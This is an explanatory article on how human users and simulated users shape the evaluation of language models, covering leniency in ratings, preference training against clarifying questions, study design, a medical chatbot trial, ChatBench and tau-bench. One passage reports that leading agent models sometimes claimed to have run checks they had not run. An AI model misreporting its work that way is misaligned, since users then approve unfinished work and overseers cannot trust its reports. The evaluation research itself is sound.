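In the crosswords, users rated TextDavinci as clearly more helpful than the other models, but it significantly improved the accuracy of their letters in only one of the five puzzles. In another puzzle, people did worse with TextDavinci and its smaller relative TextBabbage, both trained to follow instructions. Lee and colleagues suspect that users mistook confident, fluent wrong answers for help.

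The quiz gives a mixed picture. Users answered multiple-choice questions and could put their own questions to a model.

| Model | Users' accuracy | Users' helpfulness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 69% | 4.60 |
| Jumbo | 54% | 3.26 |
| TextBabbage | 52% | 3.84 |
| Davinci | 48% | 3.52 |

The best model got the best rating, so the ratings weren't entirely misleading. Among the other three, accuracy differed by little more than chance would produce, but users rated TextBabbage higher than Jumbo by too much for chance to explain, and they also found it more fluent. This fits the idea that people give fluent writing higher ratings when they can't easily see which model is helping, although three models are too few to establish it.

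Users also adapted during the quiz. Over time they phrased fewer prompts as questions and more often included the answer options, especially with TextBabbage. That model had the lowest accuracy of the four when it answered the questions alone, yet its users did best on the nutrition questions. An outsider who reads only the model's unaided answers could therefore rate it low and miss what users achieved with it.

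In the summarising task, users and outside annotators disagreed about how well the models had done. This disagreement alone doesn't show that the users were lenient. Users know what they wanted, while outsiders may notice errors that users missed. Deciding whose judgment is more accurate requires a third measure, such as an answer key.

An answer key also shows which errors produced a leniency figure. If users accept 85 of 100 final answers and 75 are right, they may have accepted 10 wrong answers and rejected no right ones, or accepted 15 wrong answers and rejected 5 right ones. The two cases need different remedies, so the evaluator should report both kinds of error. If there is no key, outside experts can judge the final answer without reading the exchange, so the user's corrections and the model's apologies don't influence them.

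All four HALIE models are out of date, but users' approval can still be misleading with current models. In October 2026, Arena reported that in 90,000 agent sessions with 27 models, even the leading models sometimes claimed to have run checks they had not run. A user who believes such a claim will approve unfinished work. Comparing users' approvals with these failures in each session would show how lenient users are.

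### Preference data and the user's wording

Developers also train models on people's choices. Arena has used 5 million votes to train image generators. Since July 2026, it has also ranked models with reward models, programs that learn to predict people's preferences (*Product Changelog*, Arena, 2026). According to Arena's policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models there. Any help or leniency in the data can then affect how the next model behaves as well as where it ranks.

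One risk is that the requests in the data no longer look like what people would naturally write. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023), in *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, studied this with prompts from users of the image generator Midjourney. They grouped 169,620 English prompts into 107,051 threads, each a series of attempts at one picture, and treated a user's request for a larger version of an image as a sign of satisfaction.

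The prompts behind these chosen images were longer than the others, averaging 16.7 words against 14.8. They also contained more of what the researchers call magic words, such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which describe nothing in the scene but have a reputation for producing attractive pictures. The chosen prompts were also more predictable to a language model. In threads of at least ten prompts, the wording shifted in these same directions from one attempt to the next.

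Two processes could produce this drift. Users may notice they left something out and add it, which makes prompts longer and better. They may also pick up a style that Midjourney handles well. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs of both but did not measure how much each contributed. Magic words and repeated words are the best evidence for the second, because they add little information.

They also found that prompts that grew over a thread had started shorter than prompts that shrank, and that the two groups finished at similar lengths. The difference at the start is partly automatic, since a short prompt has more room to grow. But chance alone would have left the prompts that grew longer at the end than the ones that shrank.

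These effects are small. A classifier that saw only the prompt predicted whether the user had chosen an image with 58 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Only 645 threads were long enough to show the trends. The study did not include training a model on the prompts, so the danger for training is an inference, though a reasonable one. If the data pair good pictures mainly with prompts like "dog, beach, 8K, highly detailed", a model trained on them gets few examples of prompts like "a dog on a beach", which is how a newcomer would ask.

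A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the whole thread and pairing the chosen picture with the first prompt as well as the last. This works when the user changed only the wording of the prompt. If the user added that the dog should be brown, pairing the picture with the first prompt would teach the model to guess the colour, so someone first has to check whether the user's changes added information.

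### Preference training and clarifying questions

Preference data can also affect whether a model asks questions before it answers. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 conversations between people in which one person was a teacher, an emotional supporter or a persuader. At each of that person's turns, they had a model write the next message from the same history. They then counted three grounding acts: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and plain acknowledgements such as "I see".

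GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5 percent less likely to contain these acts than people's. To look for a cause, the researchers trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and tested it at ten points in each. In the first stage, it learned to imitate good answers, which made no detectable difference. In the second, it learned from pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. The longer this second stage lasted, the less closely the model matched people in when it used each of the three acts.

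This is only limited evidence that preference training stops models from asking questions. Follow-up questions fell from 20 to 16 percent of messages, but clarifying questions rose from 0.47 to 0.93 percent, and acknowledgements also rose. The match with people's timing worsened throughout. The preferences were synthetic, so the experiment provides no evidence about human raters.

A second test did use human preferences. It examined the Archangel models, which other researchers had trained on several sets of human feedback. The three acts became 7 percent less common on average after one method of preference training and 12 percent less common after another. Agreement with people's timing fell by about 40 percent with both. Because those averages cover all three acts, we can't tell from them how much clarifying questions declined.

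A likely reason is that, in the synthetic data, questions of any kind appeared in 13.8 percent of the preferred answers, compared with 18.4 percent of the rejected ones. Shaikh and colleagues argue that people who judge a single reply tend to agree on qualities such as relevance and clarity, which favours an immediate answer. People who only read the reply also don't have to deal with the consequences of a wrong guess.

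More questions would not necessarily be an improvement, and a developer who rewarded every question would probably get an irritating model. When the researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to clarify and follow up, follow-up questions rose from 11 to 42 percent of its messages in the emotional-support conversations, compared with 28 percent for the human supporters. Its clarifying questions matched the places where people had asked them no better than before.

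### Scoring a reply by later turns

An alternative is to judge a reply by how the conversation continues. The agent leaderboard already does this for evaluation by counting corrections and praise. CollabLLM, a training method from 2025, has a simulated user continue the conversation after a candidate reply, then rewards the reply based on how the conversation turns out. The quality of that reward depends on the simulated user, which may be easier to satisfy than a person.

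Scoring a model on later turns can still give the wrong result if the score relies on the user's reactions. Suppose a request is ambiguous, and a model that guesses picks the right meaning 70 percent of the time. The user notices 70 percent of the wrong guesses and successfully corrects them. A solved task earns 1 point, minus 0.2 if the user has to correct the model and 0.1 if the user has to answer a question. A model that asks first always gets the task right.

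| What the score counts | Guess at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| User's approval of the first reply | 0.79 | 0 |
| User's reactions to the whole conversation | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Checked result of the whole conversation | 0.87 | 0.90 |

In the first row, asking a question scores zero because it doesn't solve the task. Guessing gets credit for the 70 percent of guesses that were right and the 9 percent that were wrong but went unnoticed. When later turns are included, asking scores above zero, but the unnoticed errors still count as successes and guessing still scores higher. Asking scores higher than guessing only when the answers are checked.

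The ranking of guessing and asking also depends on the assumed numbers. If users noticed every wrong guess, guessing would score 0.94 and asking 0.90 even with checked answers, because correcting an occasional mistake would burden users less than answering a question every time. Later-turn scores therefore need a sample of checked outcomes and a realistic estimate of how much a correction burdens the user. Without them, training could reward a model for errors that nobody catches.

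### How the errors could reinforce each other

These effects could form a loop. Raters prefer a confident guess to a clarifying question, so training makes guesses more common. When a guess is wrong, users correct it, and the conversation still ends in approval. Training the next model on those approvals would make it even less likely to ask.

The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. The preference against questions has been measured, but in synthetic data. Human preference data was associated with a modest fall in the three grounding acts combined. In the repair counts, users reworded requests more often with models than with a human assistant, though not all of that rewording compensated for bad guesses. Arena's old steerability score gave credit for corrected mistakes, but nobody has shown that a developer trained a model to raise that score. Developers do train on votes,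 at least for image generators. The claim that repaired conversations make later language models guess more is an inference, and no study described here followed a model through the full cycle.

Some pressures work against this loop. Users who get tired of correcting a model can vote against it, complain or leave, and developers have commercial reasons to notice. Arena revised its score after it saw that the newest models needed fewer corrections, whereas an unchecked loop would produce models that needed more.

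There also seems to be no published measurement of how much users' help changes the gaps between models on a live leaderboard. LMArena's comparison of first and later votes comes closest, but it mixes corrections with inherited replies and changes of subject. For a better measurement, an analyst could mark which follow-ups were corrections in the 140,000 conversations that LMArena released, then calculate one set of ratings from votes after a single exchange and another from votes after a correction. Because people correct models more on hard tasks, the two sets of conversations would need similar tasks. A voting site could avoid this problem by asking some visitors to vote twice, once on the first replies and again after their follow-ups, so that both votes cover the same request and the same two models.

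## Designing user studies that separate the person from the model

Votes and approvals record what people thought of a conversation. To measure how much the model contributed, a researcher needs tasks with known answers and has to score people alone, the model alone, and the two together.

### The comparison arms

An arm of a study is a set of trials that share the same conditions. A full design has four arms: people alone, the model alone, people with the model, and people with a weaker model. Every arm uses the same tasks and scoring. The researcher assigns people to arms at random so that skilled people aren't concentrated in one arm.

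| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| People with the model, and people alone | How much access to the model helps people like these |
| People with the model, and the model alone | How much the exchange adds to the model's unaided ability, or takes away |
| People with the model, and people with a weaker one | How much the choice of model matters once people are using it |
| The model alone, and the weaker one alone | How far apart the models are on fixed inputs |

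Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that studies of AI assistance typically include only the arms in the top row. Those two arms can show that a model is useful, but not whether people did better by adopting its answers or by correcting them.

The help effect is the joint score minus the model's solo score, so it includes everything the person contributed, even answers they already knew. If the shopper works out that the jacket cost €100 and submits that while the model's answer is still €96, the joint score is 1 even though the model contributed nothing to the correct answer. Researchers should therefore record the model's last answer as well as the one the person submits.

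The arm with the weaker model works somewhat like a placebo. People in it also type out the problem, read a reply and spend longer on the task, all of which may help even if the reply is useless. If they do as well as people with the strong model, the strong model's extra ability isn't improving the result. Participants shouldn't know which model they have.

Some researchers use a stricter standard, called synergy, which requires the pair to beat the better of its two members. In an example from MIT Sloan, people classified images of birds with 81 percent accuracy, an AI system with 73 percent, and the two together with 90 percent. If the people's mistakes were independent of the system's, at least one of the two would be right on about 95 percent of the images, so 90 percent means that people were good at judging when to trust the system.

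### Two misleading headlines

The scores below are invented. In one study, bookkeepers look for errors in invoices. In the other, householders try to find out what is wrong with a boiler.

| Tasks solved (%) | Invoices | Boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78 | 30 |
| Model alone, given all the facts | 45 | 90 |
| Model alone, given users' opening messages | 45 | 46 |
| Person with the model | 80 | 42 |
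| Person with a weaker model | 79 | 40 |

If each study published only the score for people using the model, readers could overestimate or underestimate what the model can do. Bookkeepers using the model catch 80 percent of invoice errors, but they catch 78 percent without it, and the model alone catches only 45 percent. Householders using the model diagnose only 42 percent of boiler faults, although the model diagnoses 90 percent when it has all the facts. Its score falls to 46 percent when it works from the householders' own opening messages, so most of the loss comes from what they leave out before the model has answered.

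Part of the failure is still the model's, because a heating engineer would have asked about the missing facts. A company choosing a chatbot for householders should count the failure to ask as a weakness, but a researcher measuring what the model knows about boilers should not.

In both studies, people do almost as well with the weaker model as with the stronger one. This could mean the two models are equally good, the people hardly need a model, or the people give neither model enough information. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by including arms in which the people and the models each work alone.

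### A medical trial in which users did worse than the models

A real trial had results much like the boiler study's, and is the clearest counterexample to the idea that users make models look better than they are. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 adults in Britain to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

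Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that come up in everyday life, such as a student's sudden severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions worth considering. Each participant read one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. The conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the four doctors' list. The study collected 600 answers in each arm.

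| Share of cases (%) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher. If about a third of the assisted answers named a relevant condition, about 47 percent of the control group's answers did. Participants who used the models chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent of cases, about as often as the control group.

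The middle row of the table shows where the losses occurred. With GPT-4o, 29 points were lost between the full scenario and the conversation, because users left things out or the model misread what they wrote. At least another 31 were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Participants had to sort good advice from bad, since the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34 percent of those were relevant. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7 percent were relevant, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

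Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer at first, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused its response on an incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model gave a user in Britain part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

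Two users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, symptoms that suggest bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but only one of the users had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of such bleeding. The other user's omission and the model's failure to ask about it may both have contributed. In another conversation, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, and the user steered it back to the correct conclusion. Thirty conversations are enough to show that such omissions and errors, and corrections by users, occur, but too few to show how often.

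Scoring may explain part of the gap between models and participants. Wrong conditions carried no penalty, so a longer list had a better chance of including a match, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The question about what to do avoids this problem because everyone had to choose one of five options. The gap was smaller on that question, and for Llama 3 it could have been due to chance. The participants were also acting out a written description. Someone who is really ill can feel where it hurts, but may be too frightened to describe it well.

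Judging GPT-4o by participants' opinions would have led to a different conclusion from judging it by their answers. People who had used it named fewer relevant conditions than the control group, but afterwards they were more willing to recommend chatbots for medical purposes.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are more than two years old. Newer models may know more medicine and ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether these improvements would help users. A more recent study from a different field also shows why a control group matters. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams*, found that people with AI help judged research better than teams in which the AI took the lead, but no better than people working without AI. Without that last group, the study would have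 looked like a success for AI assistance.

### The same questions with and without users

Unlike the medical trial, *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) included a deliberately weak model. The researchers took 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, and had people answer them alone or with an unnamed chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Participants earned a small bonus for every correct answer. The researchers also put each question to each model 50 times with no user.

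The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The people in the joint columns used the chatbot without first trying the question alone. People working alone have two scores, one for each model's group, because both groups also answered some questions without help.

| Subject | People alone | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78, 81 | 99 | 92 | 88 | 86 |
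| High school maths | 41, 45 | 85 | 70 | 64 | 62 |
| College maths | 28, 40 | 73 | 52 | 41 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 55, 46 | 97 | 84 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73, 79 | 72 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

These results include a real counterpart to each invented headline. On moral scenarios, people scored 72 percent with Llama and 79 percent alone, while Llama alone scored 49 percent. Someone who saw only the 72 percent might credit Llama. On high school maths, people with GPT-4o scored 70 percent, but the model reached 85 percent when given the full question, so someone who saw only the first score would underrate it.

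The two models were 25 points apart on average when tested alone, and 9 points apart when people used them. In a second version of the study, where people tried each question themselves before turning to the chatbot, the gap was 5 points.

The table suggests that the gap between GPT-4o and the weaker model, Llama, narrowed more because GPT-4o did worse with users than alone than because Llama did better. In the first version, with the five subjects weighted equally, the gap narrowed by about 16 points. About 10 of these came from GPT-4o's decline and 6 from Llama's improvement. Most of Llama's improvement came from the moral scenarios, which people could answer well by themselves.

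Chang and colleagues looked for the cause in more than 300 conversations where the user submitted a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 solo attempts. A separate copy of GPT-4o labelled the conversations. By its labels, the model gave the user the correct answer in only 36 percent of them, a wrong answer in 21 percent and no clear answer in 43 percent. In most cases, the user's first message was not a close rewording of the question. Users often asked something related but ambiguous, such as a maths problem with a crucial figure missing.

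Users could also get better results from a model than the benchmark did. On some questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in fewer than 10 percent of its solo attempts, a user working with GPT-4o reached the correct answer. GPT-4o gave the correct answer at some point in 49 percent of those conversations, and Llama did so in 43 percent of the comparable conversations. In the rest, the user reached the correct answer even though the model never gave it.

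Two design choices had a large effect on these comparisons. The first was the format of the model's solo test. The figures in the table come from letting the models answer freely, as they would in a chat. Many leaderboards instead make a model reply with a single letter, which leaves it no room to work through the problem. Under that rule, GPT-4o scored 49 percent on high school maths. Users seem to have raised the model's score by 21 points compared with that result, but they lowered it by 15 compared with the 85 percent it scored when answering freely. A comparison with a restricted model doesn't measure how much users helped, so the solo arm should use the same settings and answer format as the chat.

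Chang and colleagues also chose to disable copying and pasting, to imitate people who have a question in their heads rather than on a page. That is reasonable for someone wondering about a headache. But a pupil with a worksheet would probably paste or photograph the question, and the result should then be closer to the model's score when tested alone.

The scores for people alone also show how much groups can differ by chance. On college maths, one group scored 28 percent and the other 40 without a chatbot, so the models can't have caused the difference. A researcher who compared only the joint scores would have attributed some of that difference to the models.

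### Item response theory

Raw percentages have a further weakness when people answer different questions. Suppose Ana and Ben each get six out of ten right, but Ana's questions were harder. Their scores are the same, although Ana is probably better. Psychologists developed item response theory to separate ability from test difficulty, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains. The theory gives each person an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b, on the same scale. In its simplest form, known as the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

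P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73 percent if their ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88 percent if it is two units above, and falls to 27 percent if it is one unit below. Arena uses the same curve to rate models, but it compares two models instead of a person and a question.

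Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties beforehand, so software estimates them together by finding the values that best fit all the answers. It rates a question as difficult if people who do well on other questions often miss it, and it rates a person as able if they solve difficult questions. This works only if different people's questions overlap enough to connect them. As with Arena's ratings, the overall level is arbitrary, so the analyst can set the average difficulty to zero.

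Multiple-choice tests need one change. Someone who guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, however hard the question is, so the formula becomes

P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

AI systems can be placed on the same scale as people. In *Do great minds think alike?*, Gor, Daumé and colleagues applied an extended version of the theory to more than 300,000 quiz answers from 155 people and about 70 AI systems. The people and systems answered separately, so a study of help also needs a term for how well people perform with a system.

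### Separate terms for working alone and with AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, supply that term. Their method gives each user two abilities, θ for working alone and κ (kappa) for working with AI, and it estimates the model's ability and the difficulty of each question as well. In simplified form, with a for what the model contributes, it has two equations:

P(correct alone) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

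P(correct with AI) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(κ + a − b)))

Suppose a question has a difficulty of 1 and the model contributes 1.5. Ana has a solo ability of 1 and an ability with AI of 0.2. Ben's are 0 and 0.8. Alone, Ana has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly and Ben has a 27 percent chance. With the model, Ana's chance rises to 67 percent and Ben's to 79 percent. Ben is worse at the subject but better at using the model, so a single ability score for each person could not account for both sets of results.

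Random assignment matters here too, because if each person uses only one model, the data determine the sum of κ and a but not how to divide it between user and model. The analyst has to assume that the groups using the two models have the same average κ. If one group has better users, the estimate of a for its model will be too high relative to the other model's. Having some participants use both models, in random order, makes the estimates less dependent on this assumption. The value of a measures what a model contributes when people use it, so its unaided ability has to be estimated separately, from answers it gave alone. Ideally, that estimate uses separate question difficulties, because a question that is hard for people may be easy for a model.

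Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without AI. The models and subjects match those in ChatBench, so the data are probably the same. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B by 23, after adjustment for user ability and question difficulty.

The gap between the two models is therefore 6 points when people use them, compared with 25 points when the models work alone, so about three quarters of the stronger model's lead disappears. A smaller gap also takes more answers to detect. If about 70 percent of answers are right, a study needs roughly 50 independent answers per arm for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 25 points, and roughly 900 to detect one of 6. Studies that collect several answers from each person need more, because those answers carry less information than the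 same number from different people.

The gains of 29 and 23 points are larger than those in the raw scores, where simple averages of ChatBench's five subjects show a gain of about 20 points with GPT-4o and 8 to 12 with Llama. The curve may explain some of this, because a given increase in ability makes the most difference on questions that a person has about an even chance of answering correctly. Going from 0 to 1.5 units above the question's difficulty raises that chance from 50 to 82 percent, while going from 3 to 4.5 raises it only from 95 to 99. An estimate for a typical person on a medium question can therefore exceed the average over a set that includes easy ones. Anyone quoting such a gain should also give the raw scores.

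The shape of the curve also affects which users appear to benefit most. Riedl and Weidmann found that high-ability users did best overall, while lower-ability users gained most. Some of that pattern is automatic when gains are measured in percentage points, because people who already get most questions right have little room to improve. To show that lower-ability users really get more out of the model, the analyst has to compare gains on the ability scale.

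### Perspective-taking

Riedl and Rosas found that people's ability when working alone is distinct from their ability when working with AI. A statistical model with a separate term for each ability predicted people's answers better than one with a single term, by about five times the standard error. So a researcher can't choose representative users for a study by testing only how well they know the subject.

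People who were better at perspective-taking, which means working out what a partner knows and adapting to it, did better with the models but no better alone. The model's replies also rose and fell in quality with moment-to-moment changes in how much a user took its perspective. These changes within one person are better evidence than differences between people, because stable traits such as education can't explain them. Effort still could, since someone trying hard on a question may both explain it more fully and check the reply more carefully. Testing this would require randomly assigning some people to practise taking the model's perspective.

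Riedl and Rosas go further and argue that AI brought no benefit to people who didn't consider its perspective. The estimate was −0.07, close to zero, but its interval ran from −0.84 to 0.70. If these are units on the ability scale, 0.70 would raise a 50 percent chance of success to 67 percent. The data are therefore compatible with either a useful benefit or harm.

They also use the results to argue that people don't just copy the model's answers. On questions the model couldn't solve alone, people still did better with it than without it, by 0.80 on the ability scale, which would raise a 50 percent chance of a correct answer to 69 percent. They couldn't have gained this by copying the answer the model gives by itself. But this doesn't show that the person supplied the solution, because in ChatBench the models often reached the answer once a user had rephrased the question. People who answered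 alone first also had a second try at the question. To measure how much the second try helps, a study needs a group that answers twice without AI.

### Feedback and learning

In a half-hour study, participants are still learning what the model can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, suspected that such studies had underestimated how well people and AI can work together. They re-examined the 74 studies in an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The tasks ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices and writing code.

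The typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants whether they had been right. Berger and colleagues compared the results with and without this feedback, and also looked at whether the AI had explained its output. They measured synergy as Hedges' g, the joint score minus the better solo score, divided by the spread of the scores. A negative value means the pair did worse than its better member.

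| Studies | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations but no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The clearest result is that joint performance was poor when people got explanations but no feedback, probably because they found the explanations convincing and had no way to learn when they were wrong. Feedback seems to have helped when people had explanations to check, and made no clear difference otherwise.

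These findings all come from comparing different studies. None of the 74 studies varied feedback within one experiment, and the finding about combining feedback with explanations rests on only 24 of the 370 results. Studies with feedback may also have used tasks better suited to joint work. Berger and colleagues adjusted for several such differences, one at a time, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. In the three studies for which they had data on individual tasks, people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals about it.

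Short studies may understate what practised users could achieve. Participants in the medical trial had at most two scenarios each, so they had little chance to learn what information to give the model. Studies should therefore run long enough to compare scores on early and late tasks, and should report both.

People working alone need the same feedback as people working with the model, because feedback also teaches the subject. Suppose scores rise over a session from 60 to 75 percent for people with the model and from 50 to 58 percent for people alone. Learning the subject can explain about 8 of the 15 points, which leaves 7 for learning to use the model. If the people working alone got no feedback, a researcher might attribute all 15 points to learning to use the model.

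Some of what people learn comes from the model itself. In *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowledge passes from model to person in a two-phase study of 118 people, who began by developing ideas with the model. Other studies can check for this learning simply by ending with a few new tasks that everyone does without AI.

The right amount of feedback to give participants depends on the study's purpose. A programmer sees within seconds that code doesn't run, while a patient may never learn whether medical advice was good. If researchers testing medical chatbots corrected participants after every case, they would overstate how well the public could learn to use the chatbots.

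### Whether only joint performance matters

The position paper *AI evaluation with humans* argues that the field should evaluate teams of people and AI instead of concentrating on contests between solo AI and solo humans. On this view, measuring a model without its users may seem pointless, because their help is part of how the system works and removing it gives a score for a situation that never occurs.

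For decisions about deployment, the joint score of person and model is largely the right measure. A health service that wants to offer the public a chatbot should go by the participants' scores in the medical trial, not by the 95 percent that the models achieved alone. The models' scores on exam questions would have misled it too. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams about the conditions in their scenarios, and the results were largely unrelated to how well participants did. The health service also needs the control group's scores to tell whether the chatbot is better than its own website.

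A joint score doesn't show what the model can do by itself. If the company with the bookkeepers takes 80 percent as the model's own ability and lets it check the invoices alone, the model will catch only 45 percent of the errors. A joint score can also understate the model's ability. Boiler software that sends the model a complete set of sensor readings might get close to 90 percent, but a company that had seen only the householders' 42 percent would not have built that software.

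Joint scores also don't carry over to people with different skills, and neither do the differences between models' scores. Suppose a strong model contributes 1.5 and a weak one 0.5, on questions with a difficulty of 1. Testers with an ability of 2 at using AI would get 92 percent right with the strong model and 82 percent with the weak one, so they might reasonably recommend the weak model because it is cheaper. Customers with an ability of 0 would get 62 percent with the strong model and 38 percent with the weak one, so the choice matters more than twice as much to them. A company that tests only on its own staff can't see this, so it should also recruit some people who rarely use AI and publish their scores separately.

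## Testing with simulated users

Studies with people are slow and expensive, and no two participants help a model in the same way. Many evaluators therefore use a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the human side of a test conversation. It follows the same instructions every time, and an evaluator can run it on every model and task. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations for about $5,000. By comparison, the medical trial needed 1,298 people to collect 2,400 answers.

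A simulated user also helps the model, and its help can distort a score more than a person's would. The simulator's prompt usually contains the whole task, so it can supply a fact that a real customer would have forgotten. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) lists earlier studies in which simulated participants, searchers and pupils knew more than the people they stood in for. A simulator also has the same habits in every conversation, so running more conversations makes the score more precise without removing the distortion. If developers train a model against the simulator, the model may learn to rely on those habits.

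### People in place of the simulator

The best test of this problem uses tau-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In a typical task, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The agent has to find the order in a database, follow the shop's rules and make the change. It passes if the database ends up in the expected state. A language model normally plays the customer, and it ends the conversation only when it has reached its goal. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that such a customer can't decide against the exchange.

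In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 adults in the United States play the customers instead, collecting three conversations for each of the 165 tasks. They also had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. It solved 63.6 percent of tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, solving up to 77.8 percent.

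Zhou and colleagues compared the simulators with people on four dimensions of behaviour. The table gives an example or two from each.

| Dimension | Measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Messages with a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Order numbers, emails and the like per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
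| Clarification | Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

Each measure gets a score from 0 to 100. With M for the simulator's value and H for the human one, the score is

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. A dimension's score is the average of its measures.

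The researchers also calculated a calibration error, which measures how far the agent's success with a simulator differs from its success with people. They sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, took the absolute gap at each level, and averaged the gaps, weighting each level by its number of tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent solves 90 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones with a simulator, but 70 and 50 percent with people. Its overall success rate is 60 percent either way, but the calibration error is 0.20.

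The User-Sim Index combines all this with a score for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's:

index = [four behaviour scores + 100 × (1 − calibration error) + rating score] / 6

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating people. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

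The index is a poor guide for an evaluator who only needs realistic success rates. Of the 16.7 points between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, about 7 come from communication style, which includes the use of dashes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of only 60.3, but its calibration error of 0.081 was the lowest of 31 and equal to the error between groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a higher index (73.5) but also a higher error (0.172). The lowest error is probably partly due to luck, so anyone who chooses a simulator by its calibration error should confirm the choice on new tasks.

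### "Easy mode"

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. Simulators give complete information early, stay polite, and try another approach without complaint when the agent makes a mistake. In one airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong reservation. The human customer answered "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right reservation, and told the agent to add the bags to the wrong one anyway.

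This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by changing one habit at a time. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, included nearly twice as many identifiers as people did, yet the agent succeeded less often with it than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to UserLM-8B's poor grasp of complex instructions. The study also counted reactions to errors by matching words across all messages, whether or not the agent had just made an error.

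Some of the gap between 63.6 and 77.8 percent may also come from role-play. Real customers know which trip they want to change, but participants have to find it on an instruction sheet and may misread it. A simulator with the sheet in its prompt is less likely to make that mistake.

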